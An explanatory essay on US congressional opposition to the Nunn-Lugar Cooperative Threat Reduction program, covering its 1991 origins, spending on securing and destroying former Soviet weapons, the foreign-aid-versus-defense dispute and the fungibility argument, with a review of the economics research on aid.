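# Political opposition in the United States to paying for the security of other states' weapons

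## What the United States paid for, and how Congress controlled the money

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a United States program that pays to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in other countries. Congress created it in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the Department of Defense runs it. It is also called Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. Congress authorized about $8.8 billion for the program from fiscal year 1992 through 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). Most members supported the program's central aims, but the objections of a persistent minority shaped what the money could buy and on what terms.

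### The custody of Soviet weapons in 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet military and security officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. They held him for three days at Foros, in Crimea, and seized his means of controlling the country's nuclear weapons, according to the website Russia Matters. After the coup failed, Nunn went to Moscow and discussed command of the weapons with Gorbachev on September 2, but was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute at George Washington University.

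The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in four republics: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A CIA list from September 1991, which Blanton and Savranskaya (2016) published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, showed 3,429 strategic warheads (those for long-range missiles and bombers) outside Russia. That December Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 warheads and kept control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still get loose. The 99 percent was his assumption, not an intelligence estimate. None got loose, and Blanton and Savranskaya give the American program much of the credit. That seems generous for the first year, since the United States spent less than $30 million and custody in 1992 depended mainly on the officers who already had the weapons.

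Congress put its response into a bill on a different subject, the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The Nunn-Lugar amendment, titled the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, became the second part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. The Senate adopted the amendment by 86 votes to 8, the House accepted it as part of the final compromise text, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on December 12, 1991. The amendment's findings list three dangers: the weapons might be divided among the republics in an unsafe or destabilizing way; someone might seize, steal, sell or use them; or weapons, components and know-how might leave Soviet territory and help other countries to arm.

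The act allowed the President to transfer up to $400 million to the program from the Defense Department's existing funds for operations and maintenance in fiscal year 1992, or from the department's working capital. It provided no new money. The President could not take the money from training, depot maintenance or anything else that the Secretary of Defense considered essential to readiness. The White House budget office also had to confirm that the spending counted against the legal limit on defense spending rather than the limits on other programs.

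The money could go to destroying weapons, to transporting, storing, disabling and safeguarding them in connection with their destruction, and to setting up verifiable safeguards against their spread. The work was to use American technology and technicians where feasible. Before any recipient got help with destroying weapons, the President had to certify that it was committed to six conditions, including paying a substantial share of the cost and respecting human rights. Congress also required recipients to agree to reimburse the United States in oil, minerals or other goods where the President thought it appropriate.

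### What the money bought

The largest share of the spending, about two-fifths by May 2003, went to destroying missiles, silos, submarines and bombers. Much of that equipment fell under START I, the 1991 treaty that required the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to cut their long-range nuclear forces. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised in a 1992 protocol to the treaty to send the warheads on their territory to Russia. CTR therefore often paid for destruction that a treaty already required, and opponents later raised this point.

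The program provides equipment and contractors' work instead of cash. The Defense Department usually hires American firms to deliver the goods or do the work in the recipient country. By May 2003 the department had notified Congress of plans to spend $4.27 billion, had obligated $3.51 billion (set it aside to pay for agreed work), and had spent $2.86 billion. These totals, and the project sums below, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, updated in November 2003.

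About $1.2 billion of the spending had gone to eliminating long-range bombers, missiles and missile launchers: $686 million in Russia, $447 million in Ukraine, $59 million in Kazakhstan and $3 million in Belarus. American contractors and equipment helped remove warheads, deactivate missiles and take apart launch sites. By 2012 the Defense Department credited the program with helping deactivate more than 7,500 warheads, 768 land-based intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers. The tally covers everything the program assisted, including work the recipients might have done without help.

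Another $240 million had gone to destroying Russian chemical weapons, chiefly to designing and building a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy nerve agent. House members resisted this project longer than any other.

Some of the earliest and cheapest deliveries protected convoys carrying warheads back to Russia. The United States spent $3 million on bulletproof Kevlar blankets to cover the warheads and $21 million on better security for the rail cars. Other transport security had cost $70 million by May 2003.

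Protecting warheads in storage was a bigger and slower job. The department had notified Congress that it planned to spend $414 million on fences, alarms and inventory systems at Russian storage sites, but it had spent only $164 million. This was partly because Russia's defense ministry kept Americans out of the sites until the two governments reached agreements in February 2003, so the United States had bought and tested equipment that it could not install. Spending then picked up. The Congressional Research Service later reported that appropriations for storage security had reached about $832 million by fiscal year 2010.

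The largest single building besides Shchuch'ye was a fortified store at Mayak, near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. It was built to hold the material from about 25,000 dismantled warheads. By May 2003 the United States had spent $279 million on construction, $15 million on design and $69 million on containers. Builders finished the first wing that December, and the first material arrived in July 2006.

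CTR also helped pay weapons specialists. In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that the country's two nuclear weapons centers, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had not paid that month's salaries. American officials feared that unpaid specialists would sell their skills abroad. The International Science and Technology Centers in Moscow and Kiev offered them grants for peaceful research, and about $64 million of CTR money went to such centers before the State Department took over their funding in fiscal year 1996. Another $127 million went to converting arms factories to civilian production, a use of CTR money that Congress later forbade.

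Russia received nearly two-thirds of what the Congressional Research Service could assign to a recipient:

| Recipient | Notified ($ million) | Obligated ($ million) | Spent ($ million) | Share of spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 2,779 | 2,298 | 1,745 | 64.4% |
| Ukraine | 701.9 | 634.9 | 584.7 | 21.6% |
| Kazakhstan | 177 | 159.1 | 153.7 | 5.7% |
| Belarus | 68.8 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 2.5% |
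| Other | 350.4 | 183.3 | 156.5 | 5.8% |

The spending rows add up to about $150 million less than the program's total, and the percentages are shares of the rows' sum. Ukraine's large share went mostly to eliminating missiles. Russia accounts for about three-quarters of the money that the department had notified Congress about but not yet spent, so members' complaints about slow progress were mainly about Russia.

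### The Energy Department's parallel program

Warheads are countable objects under military guard. Fissile material outside warheads is harder to protect, because it exists in bulk and an insider can remove it in small amounts. The Soviet Union never had a comprehensive system for tracking this material and relied instead on isolated sites, physical barriers and the secret police. By November 1994, the American embassy in Moscow was reporting concerns about "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear facilities.

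The Energy Department runs the American program to secure other states' nuclear material, called Materials Protection, Control and Accounting. It began inside CTR and moved to the Energy Department's own budget in fiscal year 1996, when Congress authorized $70 million for the department's share of the work. For fiscal year 2001, Congress approved the full request of $174 million for the material security program alone. The following year the Bush administration asked for $138.8 million. After the September 11 attacks, Congress raised that to about $179 million and added $120 million in emergency funds. The Energy Department also paid for projects to find civilian work for weapons scientists.

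People often call all of this Nunn-Lugar, but strictly, Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is only the Defense Department's part. The Congressional Research Service counts more than $13 billion in American appropriations from fiscal year 1992 to early 2012 when the Energy and State Departments are included. The distinction mattered in Congress because different subcommittees funded the two largest programs.

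### How a yearly program passes through Congress

CTR was first funded by transfers from other defense accounts. The 1991 act let the President transfer money only to the extent that an appropriations law also allowed it, and Congress gave that permission in a supplemental appropriations law. Congress approved another transfer of $400 million for fiscal year 1993. For 1994, the U.S. Congress's *FY94 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1993) gave the program its own heading and appropriated $400 million for it. The program no longer had to take money from other defense accounts, but opponents could now target its budget line every year.

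Since then, CTR has depended on two laws a year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets the size and rules of defense programs but does not fund them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on that act explains. The money comes from an appropriations act.

The cycle starts with the President's budget request, normally in February. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings and then meet to amend their separate drafts of the authorization bill. An opponent on either committee who wins a majority there can lower the requested sum, prohibit a use of it or attach a condition before other members see the bill. For fiscal year 1996, the House committee cut the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) request from $371 million to $200 million in this way.

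The procedure makes it easier to cut funding than to add it. The House committee has often required members who want to increase spending on one item to cut the same amount elsewhere. Each appropriations subcommittee has a spending ceiling, and members can block a floor amendment that would exceed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on defense appropriations. Neither restriction applies to an amendment that cuts CTR funding.

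Other members can try to amend the bill when it reaches the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee largely decides which amendments they may offer. The Senate usually arranges debate by unanimous consent, so a single senator can delay the bill, and ending debate can take 60 votes.

Both chambers must pass the same text. A conference committee, drawn mainly from the two Armed Services Committees, usually settles the differences. Neither chamber can amend the committee's report, so a member who disliked the outcome could do little except vote against the entire defense bill. This step often protected CTR, because the Senate was friendlier to the program than the House. The conferees on the 1996 bill settled on $300 million. But for fiscal year 2000 they accepted the House's ban on building the Shchuch'ye plant, while leaving the program's total unchanged.

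The appropriations bills go through similar stages, but different people handle them. The Defense subcommittees handle CTR's funding, and the Energy and Water Development subcommittees handle the Energy Department's nuclear security funding. An opponent who wanted to stop both programs at this stage therefore had to defeat each one separately.

Congress kept some control over the money after voting for it. Besides the President's certification, the 1991 act required a report to Congress at least 15 days before the government committed any funds. The report had to name the account the money would come from and the activities it would support. Although Congress didn't get a vote at this stage, a committee that objected had time to question officials and a record to use when it wrote the next year's bill.

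Delay could hurt the program as much as a vote against it. The United States had to negotiate a general agreement with each recipient before it could spend anything there, and it did not conclude the last of the four, with Kazakhstan, until December 1993. By the end of 1994, the authority to spend $329 million of the first $1.2 billion had lapsed.

Congress also tightened its controls over time. For fiscal year 1992 it let the administration divide the $400 million among projects, but by fiscal year 1995 it was approving or rejecting requests area by area. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010) records that a 1993 law allowed CTR to pay for housing for demobilized officers and for cleaning up former military sites. Within four years Congress had banned both uses. Later laws required American managers on site at CTR projects and yearly certifications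 about the use of the facilities under construction.

Members who used these powers against CTR objected for several reasons. Some senators argued from the start that the program was foreign aid, and that defense money should go to American forces. They also argued that if the United States paid to scrap Russia's old weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. Others thought the money was wasted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, took up this view in 1996, when it published the charge that CTR had done relatively little. Some held that Russia did not deserve the help, because of its record on arms control, its war in Chechnya and its dealings with countries such as Iran.

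## Whether the money was foreign aid or defense spending

The oldest objection to the program is that it was foreign aid, and in November 1991 this objection nearly stopped the program before it began. Critics held that if the United States was going to pay for work on other countries' weapons at all, the money should come from the foreign aid budget. Supporters replied that destroying a missile aimed at the United States was defense, whoever owned the missile.

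### Four ways to tell the two apart

Members of Congress used both terms without agreeing on a definition. In practice, four features usually separate the two kinds of spending:

| Test | Defense spending | Foreign aid | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting the United States from attack | Helping another country's people, economy or government | Reducing a threat to the United States |
| Beneficiary | Americans and their allies | The recipient country | Both |
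| Budget account | Defense appropriations | Mainly foreign operations appropriations | Defense appropriations |
| Contractors | Mostly American | American, foreign and local | Mostly American |

CTR counts as defense spending if judged by its stated purpose. Congress declared in the 1991 act that helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons was in the national security interests of the United States.

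The budget account is weaker evidence, because critics were complaining that the money was in the wrong account. But it does show what most lawmakers wanted. In 1992 they passed a separate law, the Freedom Support Act, to authorize ordinary foreign assistance to the same countries (Congressional Research Service, *The Former Soviet Union and U.S. Foreign Assistance in 1992*), but they left CTR in the defense budget.

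The contractors' nationality is even weaker evidence of whether the money was foreign aid or defense spending. In the same law that created CTR, Congress let the President spend up to $100 million of defense money to transport food and medicine to the Soviet republics. American military crews could carry the cargo, but it was still humanitarian aid.

The underlying disagreement was over who benefited. Americans gained when a missile aimed at them was scrapped, but Russia and Ukraine also gained because they did not have to pay for the scrapping. Congress called the money "assistance" and attached conditions on repayment and human rights of the kind set for aid recipients. On balance, CTR was defense spending with some features of aid, so opponents could call it either.

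Whether the program was called foreign aid or defense spending mattered because few members of Congress studied it, and the rest were likely to vote on the label. In a doctoral thesis, *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Newman (2001) reports from interviews with congressional staff that only one or two dozen members cared about any given arms control treaty. House sources described an unwritten rule that members with no particular interest in an issue should oppose it to win concessions in return for their support.

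### How the label nearly stopped the program

Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, made the original proposal on August 28, 1991, a week after the Moscow coup failed. He wanted to move $1 billion from a $291 billion defense bill to humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. Aspin argued that the main danger was no longer a deliberate Soviet attack but "chaos in a nation with 30,000 nuclear weapons," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. The Pentagon immediately objected to the proposal.

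After his own visit to Moscow, Sam Nunn combined his ideas with Aspin's. Their new plan still cost $1 billion but covered much more than food. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) quotes a National Defense University case study by Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood that lists what the plan included. Besides humanitarian aid, the money could have gone to transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons, converting arms factories and cleaning up defense sites. It could also have gone to training and housing officers leaving the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch that operated the Soviet Union's land-based long-range missiles.

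The two chairmen inserted this plan while a conference committee was writing the final defense bill. Neither chamber had debated it, and other members complained that nobody had consulted them.

The timing was also poor. Many Americans feared that the recession was deepening. On October 30 the House defeated the regular foreign aid bill, 262 to 159. Then Harris Wofford, a Democrat, won an upset in a Pennsylvania Senate election by campaigning on problems at home.

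Members of both parties attacked the plan. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, said it played "Santa Claus to the Soviet Union." Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, was outraged that the first billion dollars saved by the end of the Cold War would go to the Soviets. David Bonior of Michigan, a House Democratic leader, said that Congress should "take care of our own." Robert Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, said that if Moscow needed money it should stop building missiles and submarines.

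President Bush's administration did little to help. According to Aspin, senior officials including Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had worked on the draft, yet Cheney publicly called the bill foolish. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* reported that the White House would say only that it had "no objection" to letting the President use defense funds for the plan. Aspin and Nunn gave up in mid-November, partly because they feared that opponents would filibuster the whole defense bill. Nunn told the Senate that colleagues in both parties had privately agreed the step was necessary, but said their constituents wanted Congress to help Americans for a change. If his account was fair, these members were worried about elections and did not object to the plan's strategy.

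Within two weeks the Senate had reversed itself. Soviet officials did much of the persuading. Viktor Mikhailov of the atomic energy ministry told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle the warheads it had to destroy. He put their number at 15,000, "plus or minus 5,000," and senators noticed the size of the margin. On November 19 Ashton Carter, who directed a research center at Harvard, briefed Nunn and Richard Lugar on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how political collapse might affect control of the weapons. Carter and the senators' aides then drafted a new bill, and two days later he gave the same briefing to a larger group of senators over breakfast.

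Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, had given senators a less alarming account in September, testifying that no republic except Russia had shown any desire to hold nuclear weapons.

The new amendment offered up to $500 million for securing and destroying weapons. David Boren, an Oklahoma Democrat, and William Cohen, a Maine Republican, put the food and medicine into a separate amendment worth $200 million. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the weapons amendment, said its drafters had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of soldiers and arms workers, among other things. Mack called what remained "a legitimate aim of U.S. defense spending," according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991).

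Other senators rejected the foreign aid label on the record. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, had voted against most foreign aid for years. He said he wanted his constituents to understand that he did not regard this as a foreign aid amendment. Nunn agreed, saying, "I do not consider this aid." Al Gore of Tennessee added that nobody should attack President Bush for spending the money, since it was not aid in the traditional sense.

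The airlift was harder to describe as defense. Jim Sasser of Tennessee, who chaired the Budget Committee, was protecting an agreement from the year before that kept defense, domestic and international spending separate. The Senate had already rejected several attempts that year to move defense money into the other categories. Boren insisted that food for Soviet cities was a national security matter, because hunger might bring a hostile government to power. But he also promised Sasser that the money would move only if the President and Congress both declared an emergency. In the final law, only the airlift money needed an emergency declaration.

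On November 25 the Senate adopted the weapons amendment by 86 to 8 and the airlift by 87 to 7. D'Amato, Leahy and Wofford voted for the weapons money. Smith and seven other Republicans voted against it. House and Senate negotiators later cut the weapons money to $400 million and the airlift money to $100 million.

The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the White House supported the new version. But in the debate shortly before the vote, Republican leader Bob Dole said he did not yet know the administration's position, and Nunn said officials had expressed neither opposition nor support. A presidential endorsement is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

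Soskis gives much of the credit to the Harvard briefing and writes that several senators who had voted against the first plan changed their votes. Senators never voted on that plan, because Nunn and Aspin had withdrawn it. Soskis acknowledges that Nunn was working on the problem before he saw the study, and that another scholar's account gives Soviet officials the larger role in creating a sense of crisis.

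The Senate approved the food aid on the same day by a slightly larger margin, so narrowing the bill to weapons cannot be the whole explanation either. Together the two amendments came to $700 million of the original $1 billion. By then, senators had been told more about the danger and had agreed to call the spending national security. Both probably mattered, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

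### The argument that defense money should buy American weapons

Calling the program defense drew a different complaint, that there were better ways to spend a defense budget. In August 1995, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization in Washington, published *The Defense Budget for Defense*. Spring (1995) argued that money in the defense account should improve American military capabilities and that CTR did not. He wrote that CTR was a foreign aid program and that the State Department should manage it with foreign aid funds.

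Spring wanted the Senate to delete $365 million for the program from that year's defense bill and use it to keep open the option of buying more B-2 bombers. Keeping that option open would cost $553 million. He proposed to find the other $188 million by cutting items he thought had little to do with defense, such as support for the Atlanta Olympics, weather reconnaissance, counter-drug work and a university for the Pentagon's business managers.

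Spring wrote that there was a strong argument for a well-run program to dismantle Soviet weapons, and suggested that the Senate could restore some or all of the money in a foreign aid bill once it had proof that nobody had abused the funds. This was risky because the House had voted down a foreign aid bill only four years earlier, and Spring was not sure that the Senate would take one up that year.

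His rule was also very strict, since it excluded much that armed forces need, such as weather flights and the training of defense managers. But Spring had a point about the bomber. He expected Russia's future arsenal to rely on the SS-25, a mobile missile, and thought that an upgraded B-2 might be the only American strategic weapon able to threaten it. CTR mostly helped to scrap older missiles that Russia had already agreed to give up, so it could not replace a weapon meant to deter the use of the missiles that Russia planned to keep.

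William Perry, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, answered this kind of criticism by calling CTR "defense by other means." He and his colleagues compared its cost with that of the United States' own strategic nuclear forces, which took about $8 billion a year to maintain and operate, according to Defense Department figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. CTR cost at most $400 million a year at the time, or one-twentieth as much, and was helping to take thousands of warheads out of service.

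The comparison shows that the program was small, but not that it saved money, because the United States went on paying for its nuclear forces. The program would have saved money only if a smaller Russian arsenal had let Washington cut its own spending. Several senators had hoped for this in 1991, including Byrd, who wanted to spend the money on roads and schools at home.

Supporters also pointed out that most of the money went to American firms. This helped members of Congress with voters in their home states who might think the money was going to Moscow. It did not address Spring's objection, which was to what the money bought.

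### Which projects Congress refused to fund

In the end Congress decided project by project what counted as defense and what counted as aid. Mack had assured the Senate in 1991 that the drafters had cut out retraining and humanitarian aid. Over the next two years Congress restored much of the Aspin-Nunn plan. The defense law for fiscal year 1993 allowed CTR to help convert arms industries to civilian work, and the law for 1994 added environmental cleanup and housing for former officers. Under the housing clause in the U.S. Code, CTR could pay for housing only if it was necessary for dismantling strategic nuclear weapons and no other money was available for it.

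After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they removed these uses. The law for fiscal year 1996 banned spending on officers' housing and peacekeeping exercises. It also gave no new money to the Defense Enterprise Fund, which made grants for joint ventures between American companies and former Soviet arms makers. The law for fiscal year 1997 added bans on environmental cleanup, job retraining and defense conversion. The law for fiscal year 2000 made the bans permanent and prohibited using CTR to eliminate conventional weapons. The 1991 act had allowed the destruction of "other weapons," but the conferees now wanted the program to deal only with weapons of mass destruction.

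Housing was the hardest of these uses to defend to voters. Perry argued that without new apartments, several former Soviet republics could not disband the missile units, and so could not finish eliminating the weapons. Their laws prohibited disbanding a military unit unless its retiring officers had civilian homes, and housing was very short. He made a similar case for environmental cleanup. Ukraine and Belarus said the Soviet military had badly damaged the land around its missile bases, and they wanted help repairing it as part of closing the bases.

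Many members still said the money would do more good in the United States, and some suggested using it to house American veterans who could not afford homes. Perry's explanation of why the apartments were necessary did not address their objection to who would live in them. A member who voted for the housing would have had to explain to veterans why Russian or Ukrainian officers came first, and citing a foreign law on demobilization would have been a weak answer at a public meeting.

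The argument that such projects were necessary was also weakening. The Clinton administration had said they would help persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the weapons on their territory. By the end of 1996 the last warheads had left all three countries, although many missiles and silos remained to be destroyed.

Critics objected more directly to defense conversion, saying that it subsidized the Russian arms industry. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that most of the projects were converting factories that had already stopped making weapons. The administration replied that an idle factory could reopen, either to rearm Russia or to sell advanced weapons abroad. This was a reasonable argument about risk, but it meant asking Congress to pay to prevent something that might never happen. The Cato Institute separately complained that neither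 conversion nor housing did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Destroying Russia's chemical weapons fell near the boundary between foreign aid and defense spending. In 1998 the House National Security Committee called the stockpile more of an environmental problem than a threat to American security. The House then voted to take $53.4 million from chemical weapons destruction and to add $31.4 million for eliminating strategic arms in Russia and Ukraine. The conferees rejected the change that year. The committee's reasoning shows how flexible the categories were, since even the destruction of nerve agent could be classed as environmental cleanup.

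Most members of Congress continued to support grants to weapons scientists, even though paying foreigners' salaries looks more like aid than demolishing a silo does. But when the grants left CTR, Congress put $33 million for them and other former CTR work in the State Department's budget, where Spring wanted the whole program to go.

### From destroying missiles to preventing theft

Supporters gradually came to justify the program mainly as a way to keep weapons from terrorists. The 1991 act had already warned that someone might steal or sell weapons, but most of the early money went to moving and destroying them. In March 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. Experts then told Congress that terrorists could get material from Russia's nuclear and chemical sites, which had crumbling security and poor records. The danger that a stolen weapon could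 be used in an American city made it easier to see how better security at Russian sites protected Americans.

In 1996 Nunn and Lugar joined Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, in sponsoring the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, which the Senate attached to the defense bill for fiscal year 1997. Their amendment added $94 million for containing weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. Of this, $37 million went to CTR and $57 million to the Energy Department, which had asked for $95 million for nuclear material security. Administration officials had testified that CTR did not need more money. The House had voted to cut the CTR request by $25 million, but it accepted the Senate's increase.

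The same defense law banned spending on cleanup, job retraining and defense conversion. Congress was willing to spend more on guarding dangerous material than the President requested, but it refused smaller sums for the economic and social costs of disarmament.

In January 2001 an Energy Department task force called for spending $30 billion over ten years, more than twice what Congress appropriated for all the Defense, Energy and State Department programs in the two decades to 2012. Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, and Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel to Democratic presidents, led the task force. They described the danger that terrorists or hostile states could obtain Russian weapons or material as "the most urgent unmet national security threat to the United States today."

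The report did not persuade the new Bush administration, at least at first. The administration cut the budget request for nuclear material security and ordered a review of all nonproliferation programs with Russia. Some of its officials had doubted that the programs were an efficient use of defense money. Congress reversed the cut after the September 11 attacks, and at the end of 2001 the administration finished its review and announced that it would expand some of the programs.

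Congress also gave more money to work that it had treated as aid a few years before. Two Energy Department programs helped weapons scientists find commercial jobs and helped Russia's closed nuclear cities attract civilian business. Congress merged them, gave them $42 million, up from the roughly $30 million requested, and added $15 million in emergency money. The work closely resembled the retraining and conversion that Congress still barred CTR from funding, but a different department ran it, and members now had a different threat in mind.

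The Defense Department adopted the same argument. In its budget for fiscal year 2004, it wrote that CTR now had a broader purpose, which included helping to fight terrorism. It asked for more money for border and export controls and for finding abandoned military devices whose radioactive material could be used in a "dirty bomb," a conventional explosive that spreads radiation.

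## Whether the aid freed money for the Russian military

Even if CTR counted as defense spending, it might still have helped the Russian military by freeing money for new weapons. Opponents made this their main argument when the House debated the program on May 15, 1996.

Economists call aid fungible when it frees the recipient to spend its own money on something else. For example, the Russian government might use an American bulldozer as agreed, then buy a missile with the money it would otherwise have spent on a bulldozer. Diversion is misuse of the aid itself, such as a Russian officer selling the bulldozer. An auditor can catch the officer, but inspecting the bulldozer will not show how the government spent the money it saved.

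### What the critics said

Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican who chaired the House Rules Committee, wanted to stop CTR spending in Russia until Russia met a list of conditions. According to the Congressional Record (1996), Solomon told the House that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money." He asked why Russia could find $5 billion for its war in Chechnya and $2 billion for new submarines but not the $200 million a year it was getting from CTR. His first example of what the freed money might buy, though, was housing for Russian officers.

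Duncan Hunter, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on military procurement, said that the United States and Russia had each agreed under START I to cut their forces at their own expense. He compared them to two neighbors who agree to disarm, and said that one could reasonably help if the other needed a little money to do it, but not if the recipient used the savings to build new weapons. Martin Hoke, an Ohio Republican, said that "money is fungible" and that the United States was now paying for both countries' disarmament.

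Benjamin Gilman, a New York Republican who chaired the International Relations Committee, said that Russia "may be better able" to pay for the war in Chechnya because the United States was helping with other parts of its military budget.

Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, had not wanted to vote for Solomon's amendment because he thought the United States should support anything that reduced the nuclear threat. He changed his mind after learning that Russia had just tested a new long-range missile to replace the SS-18s that CTR was helping to destroy. He said American money was helping Russia to "sweep away the old stuff, the garbage" and freeing Russia's own money for a modern arsenal.

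The Cato Institute made the same charge that year. It argued that CTR had eased the Russian military's budget problems, freed resources for Chechnya and for modernization, and might leave Americans less safe in the long run. It wanted Congress to end the funding. But Cato also complained that the program had done little, and if that was right, the program could not have saved Russia much money.

The critics' argument has four premises:

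1. Russia would have paid for the work itself.
2. The aid replaced that spending instead of adding to it.
3. Russia spent the savings on weapons or war.
4. The harm from that spending was greater than the benefit of the work.

The critics needed all four to show that CTR made the United States less safe. Most of their evidence was that Russia was buying weapons and could therefore afford to scrap its old ones. But a government that can afford to scrap weapons may still choose not to, and in that case aid for scrapping them frees no money for its military.

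### How much money aid can free

Suppose Russia would have spent P dollars on a task without help, and the United States gives it equipment and work worth A dollars for that task. The aid can free at most the smaller of the two sums, min(A, P), because Russia cannot save more than it would have spent or more than the aid is worth. The rest of the aid pays for work that Russia would not have done, which economists call additionality.

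With aid of $300 million, the result depends entirely on Russia's own plans:

| Russia would have spent ($ million) | Most that in-kind aid can free | Least that goes to additional work | Most that $300 million in cash can free |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 400 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The last column assumes that nobody controls how Russia spends the cash. In-kind aid is safer than cash when the recipient had planned to spend little of its own money for the same purpose, because the recipient cannot turn the equipment into money for other uses. If the recipient had planned to spend more than the aid is worth, in-kind aid can free as much money as cash.

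Russia's savings could exceed the limit of min(A, P) if it wanted less of the task as it grew richer. Suppose Russia had planned to spend $400 million on destroying missiles, but with $300 million of aid it decides that $350 million of destruction is enough. It then spends $50 million of its own money and saves $350 million, which is more than the aid. This could happen with weapons, because a richer Russia might keep missiles that a poorer one would have to retire.

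The American price of the work can also be higher than the amount Russia saved. If an American firm charges $300 million for a job that Russia would have done for $150 million, the aid saves Russia at most $150 million.

A donor can reduce the saving by requiring the recipient to contribute. Suppose Russia must spend $150 million to get the $300 million. If it had planned to spend nothing, it must take $150 million from other uses, possibly including weapons. If it had planned to spend $100 million, it must find another $50 million. If it had planned to spend $400 million, it still saves $250 million, only $50 million less than it would without the requirement. Cost-sharing therefore reduces the saving least when the recipient would have spent the most anyway, unless the donor requires a contribution close to that amount.

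Congress tried to make Russia share the costs by adding specific terms to the general cost-sharing condition in the 1991 act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense law for fiscal year 1998 withheld money for eliminating Russian weapons under START II, a further arms treaty, until the Secretary of Defense certified that Russia had agreed to share the costs. The law also blocked that year's money for the Mayak storage site until the two countries agreed on a total for the American share. But Russia had not yet been able to provide its part of the money for Mayak.

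### What economists have found about other aid

Most research on fungibility concerns development aid. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, used yearly figures from 1971 to 1990, with a main sample of 14 developing countries. They compared how a government's spending on a sector such as education changed when it received a dollar of cheap loans for that sector and when it had another dollar of its own. If both dollars have the same effect, the government is treating the loan as general income, and the aid is fully fungible. If the loan raises spending on the sector by a full dollar, the aid is not fungible.

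Governments that received loans for agriculture, education and energy cut their own spending in those areas and used the money elsewhere. Only loans for transport and communications went entirely to their intended purpose. Feyzioglu and colleagues also explain why donors find it hard to prevent this. A donor has to know what the government would have spent without the aid, and the previous year's budget is a poor guide when revenue is unstable, as Russia's was in the 1990s.

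Results also vary by country. Pack and Pack, whose work Feyzioglu and colleagues review, found no sign that aid was fungible in Indonesia but substantial switching of funds in the Dominican Republic.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the freed money reaches the military. Langlotz and Potrafke review the earlier work in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?* (2019). Feyzioglu and colleagues found no link between more aid and more military spending. Khilji and Zampelli, who studied eight major recipients of American aid from 1972 to 1987, found that the aid was highly fungible and that military spending rose with it. Kono and Montinola, in *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (2012), found that aid raised military spending in autocracies but not in democracies.

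*Unintended Consequences* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2007) concluded from worldwide data for 1960 to 1999 that aid was an important influence on military budgets. It estimated that extra aid worth 1 percent of a country's economy raised the military's share of the economy by about 3.3 percent of its previous level. For a country that spends 3 percent of its economy on its military, military spending would rise by roughly ten cents for each extra dollar of aid.

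The effect of aid on military spending is hard to isolate because military spending can also affect aid. A donor may cut aid to a government that is arming, or increase aid to an ally at war. Collier and Hoeffler tried to solve this by using the political, cultural and geographic closeness of donor and recipient to predict aid. Langlotz and Potrafke object that closeness can also affect military spending directly, since a country with a powerful friend may expect protection and keep a smaller army.

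Langlotz and Potrafke studied 124 countries from 1975 to 2012. They predicted aid from how politically fragmented the donors' governments were, combined with how likely each country was to receive aid. Fragmentation affects how much donor governments spend but has little to do with the recipient's army. Once they excluded outliers, they found no general effect of aid on military spending, though they did find an increase in countries that depended on aid and were prone to conflict. Russia was fighting in Chechnya, but Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) aid was far too small to make it dependent.

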